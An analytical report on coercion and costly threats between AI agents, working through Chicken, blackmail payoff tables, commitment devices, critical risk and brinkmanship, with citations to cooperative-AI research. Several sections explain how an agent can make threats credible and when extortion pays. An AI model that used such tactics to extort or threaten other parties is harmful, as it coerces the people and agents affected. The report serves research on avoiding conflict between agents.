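# Costly Harm and Coercion Between AI Agents: Threats, Chicken and Bargaining

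## Background: games, threats and the terms used here

A costly threat is a declared intention to harm another agent unless it complies, where carrying out the threat would also harm the agent making it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a commercial example. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Another agent, Alice, announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob stays and Alice carries out the threat, she will have spent $100 and gained nothing except damage to Bob.

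Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. Alice attempts coercion, which means getting an agent to comply by making it worse off or threatening to do so. Six quantities describe the situation, and each keeps the same letter from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Alice's case | Blackmail example |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | what the threatener gains if the target concedes | the value to her of Bob's exit | 1 |
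| c | what carrying out the threat costs the threatener | $100 | 10 |
| d | what conceding costs the target | Bob's lost local trade | 2 |
| h | the harm to the target | what the advertisements do to his business | 10 |
| q | the chance that the target refuses | | |
| p | the chance that the threatener carries out a refused threat | | |

The last column gives values, in arbitrary units, for the blackmail example used throughout the report. Since p applies only to refused threats, the chance that a given threat ends in harm is q times p. If targets refuse half the time and threateners follow through on one refusal in five, one threat in ten ends in harm to both sides.

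### Payoffs, equilibria and working backwards

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players can be people, firms, countries or AI agents. A payoff is a number for how much a player wants an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. In a payoff table, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell lists both payoffs, with the row player's first.

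A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If everyone else drives on the left, the best response is to drive on the left too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, so a game can have more than one. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would help one player without hurting another. If two people divide $10, an even split and a split of $9 to $1 are both efficient, but taking $4 each and burning the rest is inefficient because they could have shared the other $2.

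Payoff tables suit games in which players choose without seeing each other's moves. When players take turns, the usual tool is backward induction. Turocy and von Stengel (2003) define it in *Game Theory* as working out the best choice at the last move, taking that choice as given, and proceeding back towards the start. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) apply it to the trust game. Player 1 may give $10 to player 2, and the money triples on the way. Player 2 may then return any part of the $30. Player 2 gains nothing by returning money and so keeps it all. Player 1 foresees this and gives nothing, although both would have been better off if player 1 had given the $10 and player 2 had returned $15.

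The same reasoning works against Alice, who moves last. After Bob refuses, she must decide whether to spend $100 when it can no longer make him leave. Backward induction predicts that she will keep her money and that Bob, expecting this, will stay. A threat works on a target who reasons this way only if it is credible, meaning that the target has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out. One source of credibility is commitment, a step that binds an agent's later choice so that it will act as announced even when that no longer serves its interests.

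### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Most of the vocabulary for conflict between agents with partly shared interests comes from two small games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if they both confess than if they both stay silent. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash.

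In the table below, "cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to "yield" in Chicken, and "defect" to "stand firm".

| Row player's move | Prisoner's Dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: other defects | Chicken: other yields | Chicken: other stands firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / yield | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Defect / stand firm | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | −10, −10 |

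In both games, a player does best to take advantage of an opponent who cooperates or yields, getting 2 rather than 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 rather than 0 in Chicken. The games differ when the opponent is aggressive. A Prisoner's Dilemma player who faces a defector does best to defect too, for 0 rather than −1, while a Chicken player who faces someone standing firm does best to yield, for −2 rather than −10.

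The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) names four payoffs. T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires T > R > P > S, and Chicken swaps the last two, giving T > R > S > P.

That small change leads to a different problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does (it "strictly dominates" cooperating), so a player doesn't need to know anything about its opponent. The only equilibrium is mutual defection at 0, 0, which is inefficient because both players prefer 1, 1. In Chicken, no move dominates. MathWorld's *Chicken Game*, which also lists the names "hawk-dove" and "snowdrift", gives the same two pure equilibria (equilibria without randomising), in each of which exactly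 one player yields. The firm player gets 1 and would get 0 by yielding, while the yielding player gets −2 and would get −10 by standing firm. Both equilibria are efficient, but each player prefers a different one, and nothing in the table favours either. If each aims for the equilibrium it prefers, both stand firm and get −10.

Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this equilibrium selection problem important and understudied for AI systems. Much of the work they review aims to compute or learn some equilibrium, which does little to help two agents that have each learned a different one.

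Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose the other player stands firm with chance x. Yielding then brings −2x on average. Standing firm brings 1 with chance 1 − x and −10 with chance x, an average of 1 − 11x. A player will randomise only if the two options are worth the same to it, so

−2x = 1 − 11x, which gives x = 1/9.

Each player stands firm one time in nine. In 81 games, on average, they collide in 1, both yield in 64, and one of them wins in the other 16. Each player's average payoff is −2/9. Both would do better by always yielding, but that arrangement is unstable, because either could then stand firm and get 1.

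With g for the winner's gain, d for the loser's loss and c for what a crash costs each side, the same calculation gives the probability of standing firm as x = g/(g + c − d), provided that a crash costs more than yielding does. If the cost of a crash rises from 10 to 100, each player stands firm only one time in 99, collisions fall to 1 in 9,801 and the average payoff rises to −2/99. So in this equilibrium a worse crash leaves both players better off, because it makes them yield more often. This offers little reassurance, since the result requires two players who know each other's payoffs and randomise in exactly the right proportions, and it does not cover players who have each settled on standing firm. It also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, whereas the argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends only on their order.

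When players take turns, moving first is an advantage in Chicken but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the second Chicken player can see the first player's move, backward induction implies that the first stands firm and the second yields. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player defects whatever the first does. A player that can convincingly commit to standing firm before a game of Chicken gains the same advantage as a first mover. The blackmail example uses the payoffs from the Chicken table, but in that example only one side can threaten.

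### Why AI agents may meet such games

*Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, divides interactions into three classes. In fully cooperative interactions, agents share all their objectives. In fully competitive ones, their objectives are opposed, so one side's loss is the other's gain. In mixed-motive ones, their interests partly overlap and partly conflict. This third class includes both games above and, in the Foundation's view, virtually all dealings between people. Costly threats belong to it because agents with identical objectives have no use for them, and no act can hurt both agents when their interests are exactly opposed.

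In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the same foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to meet in such settings increasingly often. Firms and armed forces have a reason to deploy systems that can act and adapt without waiting for a human, because these systems have a competitive advantage. Wider deployment then leads the agents to meet more often. When the report came out in February 2025, deployed groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare.

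Many of these agents will serve rival principals, the people or organisations for whom they act. An agent that serves Alice faithfully will pursue her side of a quarrel with Bob. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues hold that alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its principal wants, cannot by itself prevent conflict. They use "conflict" broadly, for any mixed-motive outcome that is not Pareto efficient. This definition covers the case in which Alice carries out her threat, but it excludes some successful coercion. If Bob gives in at once, with payoffs of 1 to Alice and −2 to Bob, the outcome is efficient and so does not count as conflict, even though Alice has coerced him.

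Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two agents who hardly disagree jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two. Each agent values that quality just as humanity does, but also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, which they split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then does best by dropping to 5. The undercutting continues down to 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' aims as close to humanity's as one likes without changing the result. The example is related to the Prisoner's Dilemma and involves no threats, but it shows that nearly aligned agents don't always produce nearly good outcomes, so near-alignment alone is not a reason to dismiss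 the problem of coercion between AI agents.

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues in its course that developers have a commercial incentive to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit as well as helpful, rather than simply friendly. It grants that AI systems need not behave like selfish humans. It also grants that the language models of the time were accommodating and not very strategic, so its case then rested on incentives rather than a record of harm. Researchers have since begun to test coercion between such models directly, as in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026).

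Technology may also change the quantities in the table of symbols. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI could make coercion cheaper and harder to detect, for instance if skill at attacking other AI systems grows faster than skill at defending them. An agent that can cripple a rival's operations at little expense has a small c and a large h. They also call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system that can bind itself to erase what it learns in a negotiation offers an assurance that no human negotiator can match. The same ability would let it bind itself to carry out a threat. (They do not think the effects all run one way: AI systems might also mediate disputes or monitor agreements.)

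Software also differs from earlier players in that others can inspect it. If an agent's source code is available, another agent can run it to learn what it will do in the actual game. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies this situation. Conitzer and Oesterheld return to the trust game to show how much simulation could matter. Player 2, holding $30, may be the real player or a copy that player 1 is running to find out whether the real one would pay anything back. If it is the copy, paying back persuades player 1 to hand over the money in the actual game. An agent that cannot tell which it is therefore has some reason to pay, and the conclusion of ordinary backward induction no longer follows automatically.

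If Alice can run a copy of Bob's agent before making a threat, she learns whether the threat would succeed. When Bob's agent hears a threat, it cannot be sure that it isn't that copy. If it is the copy, refusing may prevent Alice from making the real threat.

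## How the power to do costly harm creates a game like Chicken

In *The Game Theory of Blackmail*, a 2019 post on an online forum for AI alignment research, Linda Linsefors argues that one agent's ability to use up some of its own resources to make another worse off is enough to create a game like Chicken. The first agent can demand something in return for holding back, and it will be tempted to do so whenever it expects the other to give way.

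Conitzer imagines this between two self-driving cars. The first car asks whether the second car's occupant would take back control and pull over if the first tailgated. The second won't answer, so the first assumes the answer is yes and tells it to move aside. When the second calls this a bluff, the first asks whether the second is willing to take the chance. For the first car, c is the added risk of crashing while tailgating, and g is an open lane.

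Linsefors argues that AI researchers should care about Chicken. She assumes that AI systems will need to act well among other agents, for instance because several AIs of similar power exist at once, and that toy models like the Prisoner's Dilemma are useful. She also mentions agents that never meet but simulate each other and make threats on that basis. She argues that anyone who studies the Prisoner's Dilemma for these reasons has the same reasons to study Chicken. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda on conflict involving advanced AI, prints the two games side by side.

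Her argument doesn't need the premise that the agents have similar power, since a weak agent that can damage a strong one can also blackmail it. The premise about toy models is riskier for Chicken than for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because results in Chicken depend on the sizes of the payoffs, which are invented in a toy model.

### The table and its equilibria

Linsefors's numbers are those of the blackmail example. The target's payoff comes first in each cell.

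| Target's policy | Threatener does not blackmail | Threatener blackmails |
|---|---|---|
| Give in if blackmailed | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Refuse if blackmailed | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |

There is no column for a threatener who makes a threat and then drops it. Refusal leads to harm automatically, so p = 1.

Suppose the target's policy is to give in. The threatener then gets 1 by blackmailing rather than 0 by not blackmailing, and the target loses 2 by giving in rather than 10 by refusing. Neither gains by changing its policy alone, so blackmail with concession is an equilibrium.

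Suppose the target refuses with chance q. Blackmail brings the threatener 1 with chance 1 − q and −10 with chance q, an average of 1 − 11q. If q is at least 1/11, this is no better than the 0 it gets by not blackmailing. A target that nobody blackmails gets 0 under any policy, so it has no reason to change either. Every refusal rate from 1/11 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium without blackmail.

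These are the only equilibria. If the threatener blackmails with any positive probability, the target does strictly better by always giving in, and the threatener then does best to blackmail every time.

With letters in place of numbers, the threatener gains g with chance 1 − q and loses c with chance q. A threat pays on average only if

(1 − q)g − qc > 0, which gives q < g/(g + c).

In this condition, the threatener bears a cost only when the target refuses. *Credible commitments* contrasts this with promises, which cost their maker when they work. The target's stakes, d and h, do not appear in the condition and affect the threatener only through their influence on q. The threatener has to estimate q, so an overconfident one will make threats that lose it money.

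If the threatener carries out its threat only with probability p, it loses pc on average when the target refuses, and the threshold rises to g/(g + pc). The target does better by giving in if d < ph, which is the same as p > d/h. In the blackmail example, the target does better by giving in to any threat with more than a one-in-five chance of being carried out.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example in dollars. The threatener demands $1,000 and has a button that would destroy the target's entire $10,000 but cost her $500 to press. The table below compares this with the blackmail example and with versions where the button costs her more. The column for g/(g + c) assumes that she always follows through.

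| Case | g | c | d | h | Threat pays if q is below g/(g + c) | Giving in pays if p is above d/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail example | 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1/11 | 1/5 |
| Button costs $500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2/3 | 1/10 |
| Button costs $5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| Button costs $10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1/11 | 1/10 |

The post proposes a rule of thumb that extortion works well only if g/c is above 1, d/(h − d) is below 1 and h/c is above 1. The first condition holds when the threatener would gain on average even if the target refused half the time. The second holds when the target would do better by giving in even if the threatener followed through only half the time. By this rule, extortion would not work well in Linsefors's example, which meets only the second condition. There, g/c is 0.1, d/(h − d) is 0.25 and h/c is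 exactly 1.

The condition on h/c is harder to defend. It compares one agent's loss with another's, but different agents' payoffs have no common unit in game theory. Doubling all the target's payoffs would double h/c without changing any equilibrium. In the post's supporting example, the button destroys all the threatener's own money, and the threat is implausible. But that change also cuts g/c from 2 to 0.1, which is enough to explain why the threat is implausible.

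### How close this comes to Chicken

Linsefors says that blackmail and Chicken are essentially the same game. Her definition of Chicken amounts to the payoff order T > R > S > P, plus the condition that mutual cooperation is Pareto efficient even when the players can randomise.

Her blackmail table comes close to fitting this definition if blackmailing counts as defecting for the threatener and refusing counts as defecting for the target. The threatener gains 1 by blackmailing a target that gives in, and saves itself 10 by leaving a refuser alone. A blackmailed target does better to give in. But the two cells on the left of the table, where there is no blackmail, are identical, so neither player's payoff there depends on whether the target's policy is to refuse or give in. Chicken requires those cells to differ, because a driver gains 1 by standing firm against someone who yields.

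Only one side can start the game of blackmail, and the target can never come out ahead, since its best result is 0. For the target, giving in "weakly dominates" refusing, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. In Chicken, by contrast, no move dominates another, even weakly.

The equilibria without blackmail are therefore fragile. If the threatener blackmails by mistake one time in a thousand, a target that refuses loses 10 each time instead of 2, so it would do better to give in. Game theorists often discard equilibria that such small errors would upset. By that standard, if the threat really is carried out automatically, the only equilibrium left is the one that favors the threatener, in which it blackmails and the target gives in.

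In another respect, the target is better placed than a driver in Chicken. With these payoffs, each driver in the mixed equilibrium stands firm one time in nine, whereas a target needs to refuse only one threat in eleven to make blackmail unprofitable. Less resistance is enough to deter a threatener because one who keeps quiet loses nothing, while a driver who yields may still lose 2. That possible loss, d, is therefore subtracted in the threshold for Chicken, g/(g + c − d), but does not appear in the threshold for blackmail.

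The games also differ in how often the worst outcome happens. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, the drivers crash once in 81 games on average. One-sided blackmail has no equilibrium in which the target refuses a threat and the threatener carries it out. If that happens, the cause must be something the payoff table leaves out, such as a wrong guess about the other side's policy.

Blackmail does share with Chicken a contest over which equilibrium the players end up in. The threatener prefers the one where it gets 1 rather than 0, and the target prefers the one where it gets 0 rather than −2. If the target can commit to refusing, and show that it has, before the threatener commits to anything, the threatener leaves it alone. If the threatener can commit first, the target pays. Linsefors stresses this similarity, and her comparison is right about it.

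### When both sides can do harm

Suppose the target of the button threat also has a button. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, pressing it destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the target's own. If the target is certain to press it after the threatener carries out her threat, the effect is the same as if only she had a button and pressing it cost her $2,500 and the target $11,000. The probability of refusal above which she loses money on average by making the threat falls from 2/3 to 2/7.

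The counterthreat works only by making the threatener less willing to start. If the threat is certain to go ahead, the larger h makes giving in slightly more attractive to the target. Pressing the second button is also costly and comes too late to save the $10,000, so the target may have as much trouble making its counterthreat believable as the threatener has with her threat. The post suggests that retaliation is psychologically easier to commit to than extortion. That may be true of people, but we can't infer from it how an AI agent would behave.

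A counterthreat only responds to harm. If both agents can also make demands, the result depends on what they demand. Suppose each agent in the blackmail example can threaten the other, over separate things, and both always give in. If neither threatens, both get 0. If only one threatens, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. If both threaten, each gains 1 and loses 2, for a total of −1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma (1 > 0 > −1 > −2), because each agent does better by threatening whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither threatened. If each refuses at least one threat in eleven, neither gains by threatening and the dilemma disappears.

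Now suppose both agents want the same thing, so that insisting on it means threatening the other and refusing the other's threat. If only one insists, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. If both insist, each loses 10 by carrying out its own threat and another 10 from its opponent's, so each ends at −20. This is the full game of Chicken, with a worse crash. Either side can win, and neither option dominates the other. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent insists one time in 19, so both insist in one encounter out of 361 on average. Unequal agents can have a blackmail problem, but Linsefors's premise about AIs of similar power matters here because the symmetric game requires two agents that can each seriously hurt the other.

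### Where the structure breaks down

Linsefors's claim is too broad because it covers any situation in which one agent can do costly harm to another. The target must also be able to give the threatener something it wants. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives the example of a target whose only asset is a PhD. A button that annulled the degree and erased all memory of its contents would do him terrible harm, but he cannot hand the degree over, so the threatener has nothing to demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that the threatener must be able to check compliance, because a target that can pretend to give in has less to lose by appearing to agree.

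The harm, h, must also exceed the demand, d. If h is smaller than d, the target prefers even certain harm to giving in, so it will refuse. The threatener expects to lose c and has no reason to make the threat. A demand only slightly smaller than h is risky too, because the target will give in only if it thinks the threat is very likely to be carried out. If the owner of the $500 button demanded $9,000 out of $10,000, giving in would make sense only if the target thought she was at least 90% likely to press it. If she demanded $10, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough.

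Chicken also requires that refusal hurt the threatener. As c shrinks towards zero, the threshold g/(g + c) approaches 1, and at zero a threat is worth making against any target that ever gives in. Linsefors expects costless threats to be rare, because the resources an agent uses to do harm could have gone to something else. But c also includes the later consequences of carrying out the threat, which can outweigh the immediate loss. In *extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters*, an extorter with twenty targets punishes one so that the other nineteen will give in. With the blackmail example's numbers, the extorter loses 10 by punishing. If this brings nineteen concessions of 1 that it would not otherwise have got, it finishes 9 ahead, and c is effectively −9. Such an extorter may even hope for a refusal, so a target cannot deter it by refusing.

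If an agent stands to gain directly from an act that hurts another, and asks for payment to refrain, Linsefors regards the offer as closer to a trade and would not call it blackmail. A reader put a hard case to her in which one agent would gain 1 from an act, the other would lose 100, and the first demands 90 to refrain. That sounds a lot like blackmail. Linsefors answered that some payment for not acting is a trade that helps both sides, but threatening to call off that trade unless the payment goes up is blackmail.

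Splitting the demand into a fair trade and blackmail is coherent, but the split depends on which deal counts as the starting point, and the payoffs do not determine that. If the fair trade would have been a payment of 2, the threatener seeks an extra 88 by demanding 90 and risks only 1, because it still gets 1 from the act if the target refuses. The threat is worth making unless the target refuses at least 88 times in 89. If the fair trade would have been 50, the threatener seeks an extra 40 and risks 49, so a refusal rate of 45% is enough to deter it.

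### Moves in sequence and whole policies

Other readers doubted that a two-by-two table could represent blackmail, because blackmail involves more possible moves than the table allows. Someone who holds a damaging secret can publish it, keep it quiet or threaten to publish it. The victim can make an unsolicited offer, and the blackmailer can take the money and publish anyway, or come back for more. Threateners also don't always begin with words. In the coercion trials of *Inter-Agent Influence*, agents punished the target as a demonstration more often than they made a conditional threat.

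Many of these moves change the payoffs but not the structure of the game. If giving in prevents the harm only some of the time, the target should give in to a threat that is certain to be carried out only if the chance of preventing the harm is above d/h, or one in five in the blackmail example. If the target expects one concession to bring five more demands of the same size, it expects to lose 12 in total by giving in, more than the harm of 10. So the objection is a good reason to distrust any particular set of payoffs, but it doesn't show that there is no contest between firmness and concession.

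The order of the moves matters more. *extortion and trade negotiations* sets them out as a tree. The extorter first chooses whether to make a threat. If there is a threat, the victim surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or drops it. For this to be extortion, surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and must leave the victim worse off than if there had been no threat. Carrying out the threat must leave both sides worse off than no threat, and the extorter must prefer dropping it to carrying it out. The blackmail example meets all these conditions.

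It also fails by backward induction, as Alice's threat against Bob did, because the extorter does better by not carrying out a threat the victim has refused. Six decades before Linsefors, a 1959 lecture printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) included this last choice in its table. The victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. With the blackmail example's numbers, punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 10 whatever the victim has done, so accepting is always better. Ellsberg therefore considers threats that are costly to carry out inherently implausible, and treats overcoming this implausibility as the threatener's main problem.

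Linsefors accepted that her blackmailer's threat is not credible in the game theorist's sense, but replied that people make believable threats all the same. One reader pointed out that a driver who threatens to crash his own car unless his passenger hands over a dollar is not believable in the everyday sense either. That is true, and the threat would be a poor strategy even if the driver meant it. If he values avoiding the crash at $1 million, the threshold g/(g + c) is about one in a million, and he loses on average if passengers refuse more often than that.

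Her deeper reply is that backward induction assumes a way of choosing that is not always rational. It assumes agents that choose afresh at each step, looking only at what their next act will cause. She argues that such agents predictably fail to keep commitments and do worse as a result. (*On Functional Decision Theory* gives the more usual view, that blackmail is one of several situations where an agent would be better off being irrational.) Her alternative is updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses the policy that would be best to have from the outset, covering every situation it might meet, and sticks to it even when a particular step looks bad for it. If both agents choose this way, they are in effect choosing policies at the same time, so the distinction between simultaneous and sequential games no longer matters.

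Part of this reply is mathematically sound and does not depend on agents being updateless, because any game played in turns has an equivalent table of complete policies. But the complete table for blackmail has a column that Linsefors's table lacks.

| Target's policy | No threat | Threaten, and carry it out if refused | Threaten, and back down if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | −2, 1 |
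| Refuse | 0, 0 | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

With the extra column, giving in no longer dominates refusing, because refusing is better against a bluff. Instead, the threatener's firm policy is now weakly dominated by backing down, which does just as well against a target that gives in and 10 better against one that refuses. Blackmail with concession is still an equilibrium, because the threatener never has to carry out its threat against a target that always gives in. But this equilibrium depends on the threatener keeping a policy that it would have reason to drop if it expected even an occasional refusal.

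Linsefors's table is therefore a fair model of threateners that can rule out bluffing. Her reply also explains why they would want to, since a policy of following through makes targets give in. The reader who had objected that the game is sequential largely agreed that it becomes simultaneous when agents can reliably precommit, although the payoffs stay complicated. If a threatener cannot commit itself, the game remains sequential and the threat fails.

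Thinking in whole policies does not settle which policy either side should choose. A target can reason that if it always refuses, a threatener that predicts this will leave it alone. A threatener can reason that if it always follows through, a target that predicts this will give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents with visible source code that can simulate each other perfectly, and finds both lines of reasoning equally plausible, with no obvious solution. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews research on programs that read one another. It reports that simulation can help agents cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible, and that outcomes can be unstable even under full transparency.

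Updatelessness also doesn't remove the temptation to refuse to yield. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that it can stop agents from making commitments that overlook basic contingencies. They still have an incentive to limit how far their own choices depend on the other side's, because an opponent can pressure an agent that adjusts to it. If the threatener and the target both act on that incentive, the threatener always follows through, the target always refuses, and both get −10.

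## What makes a costly threat believable

Alice's threat against Bob failed under backward induction because, once he had refused, she could only lose by carrying it out. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models this result formally. The threatener in the model can do the harm only once, and cannot commit to punishing a refusal or to holding back after a payment. If doing the harm costs the threatener anything, the threat extracts no money.

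Yet some costly threats do work. Ellsberg lists four ways to make one plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, leave the target unsure which action would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational. The first two change what the threatener will do if the target refuses, while the last two change only what the target expects.

### Binding oneself

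In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two people there know each other's limits, the first to make an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If Alice could say those words about her advertisements, p would be 1, and Bob would leave the market whenever h exceeded d.

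Outside that culture, a threatener can use a forfeit, such as a contract to pay a third party F if it backs down after a refusal. If the target refuses, the threatener loses c by carrying out the threat or F by backing down, so it carries out the threat if F is greater than c. In the blackmail example, the forfeit has to exceed 10 to secure a gain of 1, but the threatener pays nothing if the target gives in.

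A forfeit owed to a third party is weak because the third party can cancel it. In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets someone that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can threaten to sell at $16,000 unless the other bettor releases the buyer. At that price, the other bettor would win nothing. A threatener's forfeit has the same flaw. Suppose the threatener forfeits 12 if it backs down and loses 10 if it carries out the threat. After a refusal, it would carry out the threat, and the third party would get nothing. Both do better if the third party sells a release for 5. A target that expects this deal can safely refuse.

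The forfeit therefore works only if the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to renegotiate. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that it would be too hard to gather them all, or with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

A principal can also make a threat believable by delegating it. It may give an agent instructions that the agent visibly cannot change, or send the agent too far away for new instructions to arrive in time. It may also hand the dispute to someone with different incentives. In Schelling's example, a car insurer can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because the insurer has later accident claims to consider.

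He also proposes, not quite seriously, that the driver who first becomes fully and visibly insured should win every dispute over right of way. That driver no longer has a reason to avoid a crash, and no company will then insure the other driver. Insurance reduces c to zero, but this only makes the threatener indifferent between carrying out the threat and dropping it. Even a fully insured threatener therefore needs some small further reason to carry it out.

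Cutting off communication also helps, because nobody can talk an unreachable party out of its position. In Schelling's example, two bargainers correspond by letter, and each commitment is binding once signed but unknown to the other side until the letter arrives. A bargainer known to be unable to receive letters has the advantage, because the other side knows that it alone must hold back to avoid a stalemate. If both can receive letters, both may sign before either letter arrives and end up bound to incompatible positions.

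A target can use many of the same devices. Schelling argues that protection against extortion depends on refusing to negotiate, or on being unavailable or unable to negotiate. If a country's negotiators are authorized to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side gains little by threatening to raise a tariff on something else. The target can also give the threatener an excuse to back down. If Bob moves his shop just across the city boundary, Alice may be able to claim that he has left the local market, even if he keeps most of his customers.

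Binding is risky for the threatener because it may have misjudged the target. If the target would actually lose 12 by conceding, rather than 2, it refuses, and the bound threatener loses 10.

### Partial belief and the critical risk

A threat can work even if it might not be carried out, because the target does better by conceding whenever p is above d/h, which is 0.2 in the blackmail example. This threshold is the highest chance of disaster that the target will accept rather than give in. Writers on nuclear crises came to call it the critical risk, an idea associated with Ellsberg's lecture.

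A bank robbery in December 1958 shows how low this threshold can be. In *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), a column about the lecture, the economics writer Tim Harford describes an elderly woman who entered a bank with a glass of colourless liquid and a note saying that it was acid. Harford points out that throwing it would have brought her only a longer prison sentence, but the teller gave her a bagful of money anyway. When the police arrested her during a later robbery, the glass held tap water.

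The money belonged to the bank, so the teller's loss from handing it over (d) was tiny, while the harm from being burned (h) was very large. If he minded losing the money a thousandth as much as being burned, he would do better to pay whenever the chance that she meant it was above one in a thousand. Her decision to rob a bank with a glass of liquid gave him some reason to doubt her judgment, which made it more plausible that she would carry out the threat. Banks responded with locks, alarms and other systems that their staff could not override. A more convincing threat does not help a robber if the teller cannot open the safe.

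Harford also reports an argument by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. Unless the blackmail victim is a criminal too, he can go to the police, and once his secret is out he has nothing to lose by doing so. The risk of prison raises c, which gives the blackmailer a stronger reason not to publish.

Bluffing can undermine a threat that the target only partly believes. If one threatener in four would carry out the threat and the target cannot tell which, p is 0.25 and the target in the blackmail example pays. If this success attracts bluffers until only one threatener in ten is serious, p falls to 0.1 and that target should refuse, though the bank teller should still pay.

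The critical risk is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. Ellsberg stresses that payoffs and risks are subjective, and concludes that successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot fully explain. We also cannot predict the winner just by comparing how willing each side is to run risks. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* models a nuclear crisis as bargaining under incomplete information. It finds inconsistencies in earlier, less fully specified analyses, several of which had concluded that the more resolute state prevails.

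### Threatening a chance of disaster

If a one-in-five risk of disaster is enough to make the target concede, a threatener can threaten that risk instead of certain disaster. This is called brinkmanship. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) explains that the size of a threat matters because the threat can fail, in which case the threatener may have to carry it out, and because disasters can happen by accident. The threatener should therefore use the smallest threat that works. If it has only a large one, it can scale it down by making the harm uncertain.

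The table applies this to the blackmail example, assuming that the threatener always runs the stated risk after a refusal.

| Chance of disaster after refusal | Target's average loss if it refuses | Threatener's average loss from a refusal | Threat pays if q is below | Better choice for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 1/11 | Concede |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 1/6 | Concede |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2/7 | Concede |
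| 20% | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | Either |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Refuse |

At a 25% risk, the target still does better by conceding, since it loses 2 that way and 2.5 on average by refusing. The threatener's average loss from a refusal falls from 10 to 2.5, and the refusal rate it can tolerate rises from 1/11 to 2/7.

Threatening a 25% risk of disaster leaves less room for error than threatening certain disaster. If fully believed, a threat of certain disaster works on any target that would lose less than 10 by conceding, while a threat of a 25% risk works only on a target that would lose less than 2.5. The target must also be much surer that the threatener is serious. A target that would lose 2 by conceding gives in to a threat of certain disaster if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threatener will follow through. If the threat is only of a 25% risk, the target must be more than 80%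 sure that the threatener will run that risk, because 80% of 25% is 20%. Brinkmanship therefore reduces the expected loss from a failed threat but doesn't make the threat more believable.

Threatening only a risk of disaster does not solve the original problem. After a refusal, the threatener has no reason to accept even a small risk of losing 10. If it draws lots and the result is disaster, it would do better to ignore the result. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the threatener must arrange in advance a "deliberate and controlled loss of control", in which it controls how likely the disaster is but not whether it happens.

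One way to lose control is to start something that may escalate. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models two states disputing an asset that neither values enough to launch a nuclear strike deliberately. They may still fight over it with conventional forces, and the fighting creates a risk of nuclear war.

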